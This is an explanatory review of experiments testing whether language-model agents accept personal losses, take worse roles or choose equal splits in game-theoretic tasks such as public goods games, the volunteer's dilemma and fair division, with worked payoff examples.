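# Whether language-model agents accept a personal loss for the good of the group

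## What does it mean for an agent to accept a loss for the group?

A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions in an environment, over one step or many, such as editing files, spending a budget or choosing how many points to put into a shared account. It often acts alongside other agents whose results depend on its choices. In such groups, the outcome with the largest total can leave one member worse off, a problem that economists and biologists have long studied in people and animals. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) uses "cooperation" to mean a willingness to bear personal costs for a group's benefit, and a member that goes along with such an outcome at its own expense is cooperating in this sense.

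Much of the evidence on language models in that position comes from small games with explicit points. Game theorists have long used "agent" for anything that picks actions according to a strategy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. In that study, a language model wrote a strategy in plain English and then translated it into a program, which played the game. In most other experiments, the model itself chooses each move.

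### A plan that is better in total and worse for one

Suppose three agents must agree on one of two plans. Plan A gives them 4, 4 and 4 points, and plan B gives them 2, 7 and 7. An agent's points are its payoff, and the sum of all the payoffs is the group welfare, which is 12 under plan A and 16 under plan B. Plan B is the group optimum because it has the highest group welfare of the available plans. It is an unequal optimum because one agent gets less than the others. If the group moves from A to B, the first agent loses 2 points and the other two gain 3 each. A group that stays with A gets 12 of a possible 16 points, or 75% of the optimum.

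Willis and colleagues use the sum of the agents' payoffs as their measure. A sum counts a point the same whoever holds it, so 2, 7 and 7 scores the same as 5, 5 and 6. Economists often prefer a weaker standard, the Pareto optimum, which is an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Both plans are Pareto optimal, because going from A to B hurts the first agent and going back hurts the other two. The Pareto standard, unlike the sum, therefore can't be used to decide whether the first agent should give way.

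The conflict would disappear if the winners compensated the loser. Under plan B, the two winners could each give the loser 1 point, the payoffs would become 4, 6 and 6, and nobody would have lost anything. The conflict remains when the rules don't allow compensation or nobody offers it.

Now suppose that the first agent alone picks the plan, and that it cares only about its own points. It picks A, and it has no reason to change its mind. Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The term carries no praise. Plan A is the equilibrium here and wastes a quarter of what the group could have had. To reach the optimum, the first agent has to make a sacrifice, which means an action that lowers its own payoff below what another available action would give it and raises the payoff of others. (Passing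 on information that costs the sender nothing, the kind of help that *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests, is no sacrifice.)

### Two senses of loss

The first agent in plan B gets less than its peers (2 against 7) and less than it could have secured for itself (2 against 4). These two kinds of loss often occur separately, and a model that accepts one may not accept the other.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a volunteer's dilemma with three players, who decide at the same moment whether to volunteer. If at least one does, every player receives 4, but each volunteer loses 1.5. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets 0. One volunteer therefore produces payoffs of 2.5, 4 and 4, a total of 10.5. Two volunteers reduce the total to 9, and three reduce it to 7.5, with 2.5 for each player, because each extra volunteer loses 1.5 without increasing the benefit to the group.

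The group does best when exactly one agent volunteers. That agent scores 2.5, which is 1.5 points less than each of the others, but it gives up nothing by volunteering, because it would have scored 0 if nobody had. A purely selfish agent that knew the others would hold back would therefore volunteer. Either of the others would fall from 4 to 2.5 by volunteering too, so having one volunteer is also a Nash equilibrium.

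In practice, the agent does not know whether anyone else will volunteer. Let *q* be the chance that at least one of the other two does. Holding back earns 4*q* on average and volunteering always earns 2.5, so the two choices break even at *q* = 0.625. When *q* is higher, volunteering lowers the agent's own expected payoff but raises that of the others, because it guarantees that the round has a volunteer. Volunteering can therefore be self-interested or a sacrifice, depending on what the agent expects of its partners. If all three players are selfish and randomize in the same way, each volunteers about 39% of the time in equilibrium, and nobody volunteers in about 23% of rounds.

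A public goods game turns the picture around. Four players hold 10 tokens each. Each decides how many to put into a common pool; the experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. (Kumar and colleagues use these numbers for one part of a larger game, which has a second pool that two groups share.) A player's payoff is

10 − (own contribution) + ½ × (everyone's contributions).

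Each token a player gives returns half a token to that player and half a token to each of the other three. The giver therefore loses half a token for every token given, whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium is for every player to keep everything, which leaves each with 10 tokens. If all four give everything, each ends with 20, the best outcome for the group.

Each player could still have earned more by keeping its 10 tokens while the other three contributed in full. It would have collected another 15 from the pool and ended with 25, and the three contributors would have dropped to 15. When all four contribute in full, each therefore gives up 5 points it could have had, and all end up with the same amount. The game is a social dilemma because each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate.

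| Position | Payoffs | Gap to best-off peer | Own payoff if it alone had chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent choosing plan B | **2**, 7, 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Lone volunteer | **2.5**, 4, 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Contributor when all contribute | **20**, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Contributor when nobody else does | **5**, 15, 15, 15 | 10 | 10 |

The last column holds the other players' choices fixed, which affects whether contributing counts as a loss. A player in a group of full contributors earns 10 points more than it would if everyone kept their tokens, but 5 points less than it would from its best reply to the others' choices. Only the second comparison is relevant to whether the agent made a sacrifice.

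Evolutionary biologists make much the same distinction. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* separates weak altruism from strong altruism. A weak altruist does worse than the selfish members of its group but better than it would have done by being selfish. A strong altruist does worse by both comparisons. The lone volunteer matches the weak form, while the agent that accepts plan B and the solitary contributor in the table's last row match the strong form. In the biologists' models, weak altruism can spread even when groups form at random, if selection between groups is strong enough, but strong altruism can spread only if altruists end up in groups with other altruists.

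Both senses of accepting a loss become less clear when the game is repeated. Three agents who take turns volunteering earn 10.5 each over three rounds, so the optimum that is unequal in a single round becomes equal over time. A contribution that loses an agent half a token in one round may also keep its partners contributing in later rounds, which makes it closer to an investment. A one-round game with no future interaction is a cleaner test of sacrifice, but it is less realistic.

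### The assigned objective

How to interpret an agent's choice also depends on its instructions. If a model in the first agent's place is told to maximize its own points, it disobeys by picking plan B. If it is told to maximize the group's total, picking plan B shows only that it followed the instruction and correctly worked out which total was larger. If it is given no goal, neither choice is an error, and the result reflects the model's default behavior mixed with whatever it inferred from the wording of the task.

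Experimenters have used all of these conditions. Willis and colleagues asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) for strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and rotated four synonyms for each so that the results would not depend on a single word. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the standard prompt gave the player no goal.

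Their results show how much that omission matters. Six copies of a model started with 40 units each. The game ran for ten rounds, and in every round each copy paid nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a common target of 120. If the group fell short, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's savings with a known probability. When that probability is above one half, the group does best by meeting the target exactly, for instance with 20 units from each player. When it is zero, paying in is pure waste: players who each give 20 keep 20, and they could have kept 40. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested paid in anyway. (The five were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.)

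The zero-risk contributions looked generous but helped nobody. In the prompt, the researchers wrote that the group "must" reach its target and hinted twice at an equal split, but the models still contributed at zero risk when neutral phrases replaced this loaded wording. For most models, contributions fell only when the researchers added that nothing mattered except the player's own final cash payoff. The models' default therefore looks more like a habit of paying their share than a judgment about the group's interest, and the two are easy to confuse in a test without a stated goal.

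A single word in the prompt can greatly change how much a model gives away. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum and the other must accept the split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 100 units to divide. With no persona, it gave away 46.4% on average, close to the 49.1% it gave when told to be generous. When told to be selfish, it gave 22.1%.

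The prompt's wording can matter far more when agents have more at stake in the game. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents who share a simulated lake vote on a law that may remove one of them, possibly the voter. Agents volunteered for their own removal 91% of the time when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt and 2.5% of the time when they added a different one, so a sacrifice rate means little without the prompt that produced it.

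### Measures and human baselines

The sacrifice rate is the share of decisions in which an agent makes a sacrifice, out of those in which it could have made one. To compute it, a researcher has to know how each available action would have affected the agent and everyone else. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) sorts moves into a grid of nine cells, based on whether each move lowers, raises or does not change the mover's utility, and likewise for the system's utility. A move that lowers the mover's utility and raises the system's is a sacrifice. A move that raises the system's utility without changing the mover's falls in a separate cell.

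Many experiments instead report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents choose the action the experimenters labelled cooperative. The two rates can differ widely. In the volunteer's dilemma, a cooperation rate of 100% means three volunteers and a total of 7.5, which is 71% of what one volunteer would have achieved. Liu and colleagues note that volunteering shows a willingness to supply the benefit, but the group's result also depends on avoiding duplicate costs.

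The share of the optimum reached is group welfare divided by the highest group welfare possible. This measure is simple, but a group can score well on it by doing nothing. Four players who contribute nothing to the public goods game still reach 50%. Willis and colleagues correct for this with a scale on which 0 is the worst total that the game allows and 1 is the best. In their version of the collective-risk game, each of four players can keep 1 point or give it up to cooperate, and everyone receives 2 points if at least two cooperate. The best total is 10, with exactly two cooperators. The worst is 3, when only one player cooperates and loses the point without any benefit to the group. If nobody cooperates, the total is 4, which is 40% of the optimum but only 0.14 on the corrected scale, so figures from the two measures are not comparable.

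The simplest measure of payoff inequality is the gap between the best-off and worst-off agent, which is 5 under plan B. A common alternative is the Gini coefficient, the average difference between all pairs of payoffs divided by twice the mean. It is 0 for plan A, 0.21 for plan B and about 0.10 for the lone volunteer and its peers. Low inequality is not good in itself, because all three players also receive equal payoffs when nobody volunteers and each gets 0.

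Human behaviour in economic games offers a rough yardstick for judging agents. In dictator games, people give away about 28% on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, as cited by Zhang and colleagues. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's work in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception, its treatment of games in which the dictator may also take money. In public goods games, people contribute 40–60% of their endowment in early rounds and less as the rounds go on, according to the literature that Kumar and colleagues cite.

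In the dictator-game baseline, a gift transfers money to the other player but leaves the total at 100, so it shows a willingness to take a loss when the group as a whole gains nothing. In the public-goods baseline, a contribution raises the total, and the giver may hope that others will contribute too.

Comparing models with people also requires care, because people in these experiments usually keep the money they receive. According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), language models are far more generous than people in hypothetical games where they lose nothing by giving. In the same paper, agents with arbitrary group labels split ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider, keeping none, and favoured their own group. When they could keep points for themselves, that favouritism shrank in all twelve models that had shown it, from a median of about 6 points to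 about 2.

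## Does an agent take the worse role when the group needs one to?

Some tasks go well only if the agents take different roles, one of which has a lower payoff. In the volunteer's dilemma, one agent has to accept a loss while the others hold back. If no agent takes the worse role, an observer sees the same bad result whether the agents are selfish and each wants the better role, or they are willing but have no way to settle which of them should take the worse one.

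### Games in which one agent has to yield

In battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. The name comes from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together and prefer different outings. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, illustrate the game with payoffs like these, where player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
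|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either match gives the pair 5 points, 3 to the player whose favourite is chosen and 2 to the other. The player who gets 2 would get 0 by switching to its own favourite, so both matches are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player randomizes, picking its own favourite 60% of the time. The players then match in only 48% of games and average 1.2 points each, less than the 2 points a player gets by going along with the other's favourite.

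In an anti-coordination game, the players have to make different choices. In the plainest version both roles pay the same, so nobody ends with less. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an unequal version, the Battle of the Exes, in which players who choose the same option get nothing. If the better option pays 3 and the worse one pays 2, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 picks the better option | Player 2 picks the worse option |
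|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks the better option** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1 picks the worse option** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

This game is battle of the sexes with new labels. A player's favourite option is called "insist" and the other is called "yield". In both games, the pair scores if one player insists and the other yields, and gets 0 if both insist or both yield.

### Copies of one model, playing once

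Sinishaw and colleagues tested thirteen language models in these two kinds of game and five others. Two copies of a model played a single round with no messages and no history. The researchers showed each copy the payoff table, told it that its counterpart ran the same model, and instructed it to maximize its own reward. Each copy stated its probability of choosing each action, and the researchers calculated the pair's expected payoff from the two answers. They also rotated the action labels so that a model that habitually picked the first option would not appear to coordinate.

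Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers. The other eleven have 1 to 14 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

The score is 0 when the pair's total equals that of the game's worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players follow the same strategy), 1 when the total is the highest possible and −1 when it is the lowest possible. In the battle of the sexes above, those totals are 2.4, 5 and 0.

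Even small models could do well when the copies only had to do the same thing. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the public goods game and in the stag hunt, where a risky joint action gives the highest payoff if both players take it. In anti-coordination, Gemma 3 12B and several other open-weight models scored below −0.5. With two actions and equal payoffs, a score of −0.5 means that the copies chose differently a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random. Some open-weight models also did badly in battle of the sexes. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which would mean the copies matched in about 6% of games with the payoffs above.

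The two hosted models showed no such reversal. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination and about 0.5 in battle of the sexes. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict success.

The open-weight models also played larger games between two teams of two or three agents. In one of these, "best shot", a single high effort can benefit both teams, but the agent who makes it gives up some of its own payoff, much as in the volunteer's dilemma. When each agent had two actions, only Gemma 4 e4B reached the equilibrium total, with a score of 0.00. The other ten models fell below it.

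### Why identical agents collide

If two copies receive the same prompt and each independently picks option A with probability *p*, they choose differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. At *p* = 0.9 it is 18%, and for a model that always gives the same answer it is zero. A consistent model, whatever its preferences, therefore does worse than an erratic one when the copies need to choose differently.

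The same consistency helps when agents have to make the same choice. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that models from the same family match each other's choices more often than a mixed set of models does, because their answers vary less.

Thinking about the partner doesn't remove the symmetry. If one copy expects its partner to take A and so takes B, the other copy reasons the same way and they both take B. The same problem is known in computer science from networks of identical machines. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which each agent on a ring tries to choose a different colour from its neighbours, excludes deterministic greedy algorithms from its comparison because they provably fail on symmetric rings.

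Sinishaw and colleagues attribute their reversal to the copies having no outside signal or player number to break the tie. This explanation doesn't fit well with the hosted models' results. Copies with no distinguishing cue can't score much above 0 in anti-coordination, however capable they are, so GPT-5.6 Luna's copies were very probably using some difference between their prompts. The most likely difference is that the researchers queried the copies as players 1 and 2. A model could turn those numbers into a rule, such as "player 1 takes the first option and player 2 the second", if it expected its copy to do the same. If so, the weaker models could also have used the player numbers to choose different options, but they didn't.

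The agents could have scored this badly without being selfish. In battle of the sexes, two copies score −1 if both yield, just as they do if both insist. Insisting is the more likely mistake here, because each copy was told to maximize its own reward.

### Volunteering at four prices

In repeated play, agents have a record of earlier rounds. After one agent has volunteered and two have held back, the three are no longer in identical positions, and they could start taking turns. In COOPSHIFT, Liu and colleagues had three copies of a model play the volunteer's dilemma for 200 rounds. The prompt included a long-run payoff goal and a stated 99% chance of another round. Volunteering reduced an agent's payoff by 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% or 87.5% of the benefit that each player received.

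The study covered seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training. The base version was trained only to predict text, the fine-tuned version was also trained on example responses, and the aligned version was then trained further on human preferences or other rewards. The table shows average volunteering rates when the agents could see the last forty rounds, alongside two calculated benchmarks.

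| Cost as share of benefit | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned | Selfish benchmark | Group-best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% | 64.6% | 79.6% |
| 37.5% | 76.6% | 49.3% | 42.6% | 38.8% | 64.6% |
| 62.5% | 75.1% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 20.9% | 54.4% |
| 87.5% | 70.2% | 42.3% | 33.8% | 6.5% | 46.0% |

Both benchmarks are for a single round in which three players volunteer independently and with the same probability. If *c* is the cost and *B* the benefit, selfish players volunteer at the equilibrium rate of 1 − √(*c*/*B*). The group's expected total is highest when each player volunteers at a rate of 1 − √(*c*/(3*B*)).

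The aligned models volunteered less often than selfish players would when the personal loss was smallest, but about five times as often when it was largest. Unwillingness to accept a loss would not, on its own, produce that pattern. At the three higher levels of loss, the base models volunteered more than was good for the group, so the drop in volunteering after training was not entirely bad for the group.

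The average volunteering rate doesn't show how many agents volunteered in each round, but a very high or very low rate narrows the possibilities. The aligned version of DeepSeekMath-7B volunteered 16.5% of the time at the lowest cost, which averages about half a volunteer per round, so at least half of the rounds had none. Its base version volunteered 96.2% of the time at the highest cost, so all three agents volunteered in at least 88% of rounds, and in each of those rounds the group earned only 18% of the best possible total. If three agents each volunteered independently at the aligned average of 33.8%, 29% of rounds would have no volunteer, 44% would have exactly one, and 27% would have two or three.

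Agents who took turns perfectly would each volunteer in a third of the rounds, whatever the cost. The aligned average was almost exactly that at the highest cost, but probably by coincidence, because it fell from 46.0% to 33.8% as the cost of volunteering rose.

Liu and colleagues found that agents cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, even though a longer memory should make it easier to take turns in the worse role. They call this effect the memory curse. Across six games in which each agent chooses between two actions, extending the visible record from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the aligned models, 8 in the fine-tuned ones and 1 in the base models. In the volunteer's dilemma, too, cooperation fell most in the aligned models. The cause may be a feedback loop in which an agent that sees a partner hold back does the same, which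 gives its partners a reason to hold back as well.

Further results suggest that much of the reluctance develops during play. In one-off decisions with no history, the aligned models volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones. In repeated play they volunteered about 7 points less often, and the difference shifted in that direction in all seven model families. In another test, models saw scripted records of past rounds and made a single decision. Averaged over all three training stages, they volunteered 78.3% of the time when told the round was final and 81.3% when told the game would probably continue. Volunteering in this test therefore depended little on the prospect of a future reward, though the rates are not directly comparable with those from real play because some scripts showed fully cooperative partners.

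### Unwilling, or unable to settle who?

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by giving the agents a way to coordinate and seeing whether they still hold back. In the volunteer's dilemma, publicly naming one agent as the volunteer would be enough, because even a selfish agent volunteers when it knows that the others won't. Game theorists call a stable arrangement in which everyone follows a shared signal, such as a traffic light, a correlated equilibrium. If the named agent believes that the others will follow the signal but still refuses to volunteer, it is unwilling to end up with less than its peers.

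*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no conflict of interest. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shared the goal of collecting eight targets within ten steps, and they could not communicate. When a target counted only if both agents chose it in the same step, agents that simply reasoned about the scene succeeded in 96.7% of episodes. When a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, success fell to 40.7%. Neither role was worse than the other, so the failures came only from the agents' inability to coordinate.

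With the model's randomness switched off, agents labelled Leader and Follower completed none of the episodes in which they had to split up, the same as agents without labels. Prompting each agent to predict the other's move raised success to 72.7% at the normal randomness setting. The agents guessed their partner's target correctly about 30% of the time when they had to split up, against more than 90% when they had to match. Success reached 99.3% when the prompt made each agent work out whether the targets had to be shared or divided and then take the part its label implied. The experiment does not show whether an agent would accept its label if the label brought a lower payoff.

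Messages can help agents without assigning anyone a role. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open models played ten rounds of Snowdrift. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 and its partner gets 5. Players who take turns as the lone cooperator therefore average 3 points a round, the same as if both always cooperated.

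Without messages, nearly all pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B and most pairs of Granite 3.3 8B changed their action every round. They rarely took turns, since 88% of the alternating Qwen pairs and 80% of the Granite pairs switched together between mutual cooperation and mutual refusal, which earned them 1.5 points a round. Lorè and colleagues point out that a habit of not repeating one's last answer would produce the same pattern. When each player could send one sentence before every round, the share of rounds in which a Qwen agent changed its action fell from 99.5% to 12.6%. In all four games of the study, messages made pairs more likely to settle on the same cooperative action and raised their payoffs. In Snowdrift, taking turns earned no more than settling on cooperation, so the agents had no reason to agree on who should do worse. An agreement to volunteer would also need agents that keep their word,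 and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that frontier models easily break public promises.

Some models end up in the worse role when the game is repeated. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which had older models play repeated battle of the sexes, Claude 3.5 agents coordinated almost perfectly by the last rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. Players can coordinate in that game only if one accepts its less preferred option, so a Claude agent was yielding in nearly every late round. The coordination rate does not show whether the agents took turns or the same one always yielded. People can learn to alternate in the Battle of the Exes. *The Coordination Gap* describes a 2016 experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which turn-taking was much more common when players could watch each other approach an option before committing, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

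Aharon and colleagues used a game called the Bargaining Table, which combines unequal rewards with a visible cue. Two players sit at a board of disks, and each privately assigns every disk to itself or to the other. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. A natural rule is to give each disk to the nearer player. The researchers matched OpenAI's open-weight models with the recorded choices of human players.

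With no special prompting, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged only 18.8. Pairs with the larger model therefore scored about 13 more points in total, with no reduction in the model's own score. Conceding a disk that the partner will claim anyway avoids the penalty, so yielding can also benefit the model's own score if it can interpret the cue.

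## Do agents choose an equal split over a larger but unequal total?

An equal split avoids the question of who should get less, but it can shrink the total. Whether language models accept the smaller total depends on their role. A model may divide resources among other people and have no stake in the result, it may be the one that would end up with less, or it may bargain over the division with another agent. A model that gives a stranger the smaller share hasn't shown that it would take that share itself, so the evidence for each role has to be judged separately.

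### An equal split that wastes value

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three indivisible goods and two recipients, here called Ann and Ben. Ann values the goods at 45, 20 and 35 points, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Whoever allocates the goods may also throw some away.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
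| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | 70 |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | 110 |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | 120 |

No way of handing out all three goods gives Ann and Ben the same payoff. To make them equal, the divider has to discard good 2, the one Ben values most, which leaves both people worse off than in either of the other rows. Ben makes no sacrifice by moving from the equal split, where each gets 35 points, to the one that gives Ann 80 and him 40. He gains 5 points, even though he ends up 40 behind Ann.

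The real conflict is between the two divisions with the larger totals. Moving from 45 for Ann and 65 for Ben to 80 for Ann and 40 for Ben adds 10 points to the total but takes 25 from Ben. The 45, 65 division gives the worst-off person as much as possible, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Neither division is envy-free, because in each one someone prefers another person's bundle. Under 80, 40, for example, Ben values Ann's two goods at 60 and his own share at 40.

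### Dividing among other people

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems of this kind from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem. They compared the models' answers with those of the original human respondents. In two of the problems, the model was one of the recipients.

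The models mostly chose Pareto-efficient allocations, even when the payoffs were very unequal. People chose equal allocations more often. In one problem, only one allocation was perfectly equal, and 32.6% of people chose it. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did.

In another problem, the task was to divide three goods and 5 units of money among three people. Giving each person the right good left them with 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the person with 40 brought everyone to 45, for a total of 135. The highest possible total was 140, only 5 more, and it required giving one person two goods and another none. Among the human respondents, 55.1% found and chose the equal allocation. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models in none.

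For two of the models, a further test casts doubt on whether these answers show a preference for output over equality. When the models had to pick the fairest allocation from a short menu, GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal option more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Llama and Gemini still almost never picked it, and Gemini most often chose the largest total.

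The models gave different results when writing an allocation than when choosing one, and their explanations suggest why. When writing one, they often handed out the goods one at a time, each to somebody who valued it highly. This tends to produce a large total without comparing what people end up with. The unequal answers from GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have come at least partly from this shortcut. Indifference to inequality remains a good explanation for Gemini's answers.

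Those models date from 2024. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested twenty newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on a longer job. Each model acted as a manager, assigning tasks one at a time to twelve smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers treated each task as a work opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. They measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts, and efficiency as successful answers relative to their cost. For comparison, they also assigned tasks using simple rules.

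| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put group output first and accept severe inequality as a result. The inequality is clear, but it brought surprisingly little gain in efficiency. GPT-5 was only 14% more efficient than the rule that spread tasks almost evenly, and Grok 4 did worse than that rule on both measures. An allocator that aimed only to maximize output should have come much closer to the last row. The models may have been at a disadvantage, because they were given only the three most recent turns while the rules used each recipient's running record. Still, an unequal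 allocation is evidence that a model is pursuing the largest total only if the total is actually large.

### When the smaller share is the model's own

Hosseini and Khanna also assigned the model the role of different recipients in the same problem. The models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes benefited someone else at their own expense. Human respondents' answers did not change significantly when they became recipients. How a model divides things among others is therefore a poor guide to how it divides them when it receives a share.

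*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, always as recipients. In a typical question, four pirates have divided ten items of treasure, and the model is told what it received and what each item is worth to it. The models answered the same questions, in the same order, as 150 human participants.

In one version, the model was also told how much each of the other pirates valued their own bundle and the model's bundle. It could keep its bundle or swap with one of them. When a swap was available that would leave neither party worse off, every model made such a swap more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. When a swap would help the other pirate but leave the chooser worse off, most models never made it, though a substantial share of people did.

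This is fairly direct evidence that models don't volunteer for a smaller share, but it doesn't show that they turned down the group optimum. Han and colleagues classified swaps by who gained and who lost, not by whether the total rose, and a swap that costs the model 20 points and gives another pirate 5 lowers the total. The question also asked what the model would *like* to do, which invites a self-interested answer. The researchers analysed the written reasoning of three models and found that, when asked about swapping, the models mostly considered their own payoff, except when the allocation was already envy-free.

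When asked whether the share was "acceptable", the same three models more often applied a standard of fairness, such as proportionality. With four pirates, a proportional share is worth at least a quarter of the treasure's value to the pirate who receives it. People accepted shares that met only a relaxed standard about half the time, and most models accepted them far less often. A model that applies such a strict standard to its own share may reject a deal that leaves it behind its peers, even if the alternative is worse for everybody.

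#### Equal play while the agents are similar

In repeated games, some agents do hold back for the sake of a joint result, as long as they are in similar positions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents built on Gemini Pro in two games. In the bidding game, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and pay what they bid. If they all halve their bids, they keep the same shares at half the cost. In the Cournot game, agents choose how much to produce, and each unit earns less as total output rises. An agent's payoff is

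(own quantity) × (own valuation − total quantity).

When two agents both had a valuation of 15, they started at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units each, which gave each a payoff of 25. One agent then cut its output, and the other followed. By the fifth round they had both settled at 3.75 units, which gave each a payoff of 28.1 and maximized their combined payoff.

Yao, Chen and Zhang then varied the difference between the two valuations. When the difference was small, the agents still acted symmetrically, and the agent with the lower valuation passed up its most profitable reply. When it was large, both agents essentially played their selfish best responses. The change was sudden, but the researchers don't report how large the difference was when it happened.

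A few calculated cases show how choosing equal quantities affects the total. Agent 1's valuation is always 15, and the column for equal quantities shows the result if the agents pick the best common quantity.

| Agent 2's valuation | Selfish play | Equal quantities | Only agent 1 produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 and 25 (total 50) | 28.1 and 28.1 (total 56.3) | 56.3 and 0 (total 56.3) |
| 12 | 36 and 9 (total 45) | 27.8 and 17.7 (total 45.6) | 56.3 and 0 (total 56.3) |
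| 10 | 44.4 and 2.8 (total 47.2) | 27.3 and 11.7 (total 39.1) | 56.3 and 0 (total 56.3) |

Equal quantities maximize the group's total only when the agents are identical. If they differ, the total is largest when agent 2 produces and earns nothing, which happens under neither equal nor selfish play. Equal quantities give a slightly larger total than selfish play at a valuation of 12, but a smaller one at 10. Switching to selfish play can therefore raise the group's total, but agent 1 earns more at agent 2's expense.

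The table also suggests that the agents switch because the loss from choosing equal quantities grows too large. At a valuation of 12, agent 1 earns about 8 points less under equal quantities than under selfish play, and at 10 it earns about 17 less. Yao, Chen and Zhang model the agents as accepting the loss from matching their partner up to a threshold, beyond which they stop matching altogether.

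Even below the threshold, the agents' restraint was more a way to earn more later than a sacrifice for the group. Their stated goal was their own cumulative payoff. The prompt for the bidding game included an explanation of how low bids would help everyone, along with advice to match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one. In the last round of a Cournot game, when no future payoffs were at stake, an agent went back to its best response.

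#### Compromise that pays

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared 764 people with 800 agents running Llama-3.3-70B in a foraging task where partners differ in their willingness to take risks. Each player chooses one of nine locations. Locations further out offer larger rewards but a higher chance of capture by a predator. Players first forage alone, then in pairs at the midpoint of their two choices. The researchers gave the agents cautious, neutral or bold personas so that partners would disagree.

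Partners shared rewards and losses equally, so neither could end up with less than the other. A player gave up only its preferred level of risk. The task therefore tests how much weight an agent gives to its partner's wishes, but provides little evidence about whether the agent would accept a lower payoff than its partner's.

On average, agents moved towards each other, as people did. The researchers fitted a model of each player's choices in which a weight of 0 means ignoring the partner and 1 means fully following the partner's expected choice. The average weight was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, while the agents showed no detectable reciprocity of that kind.

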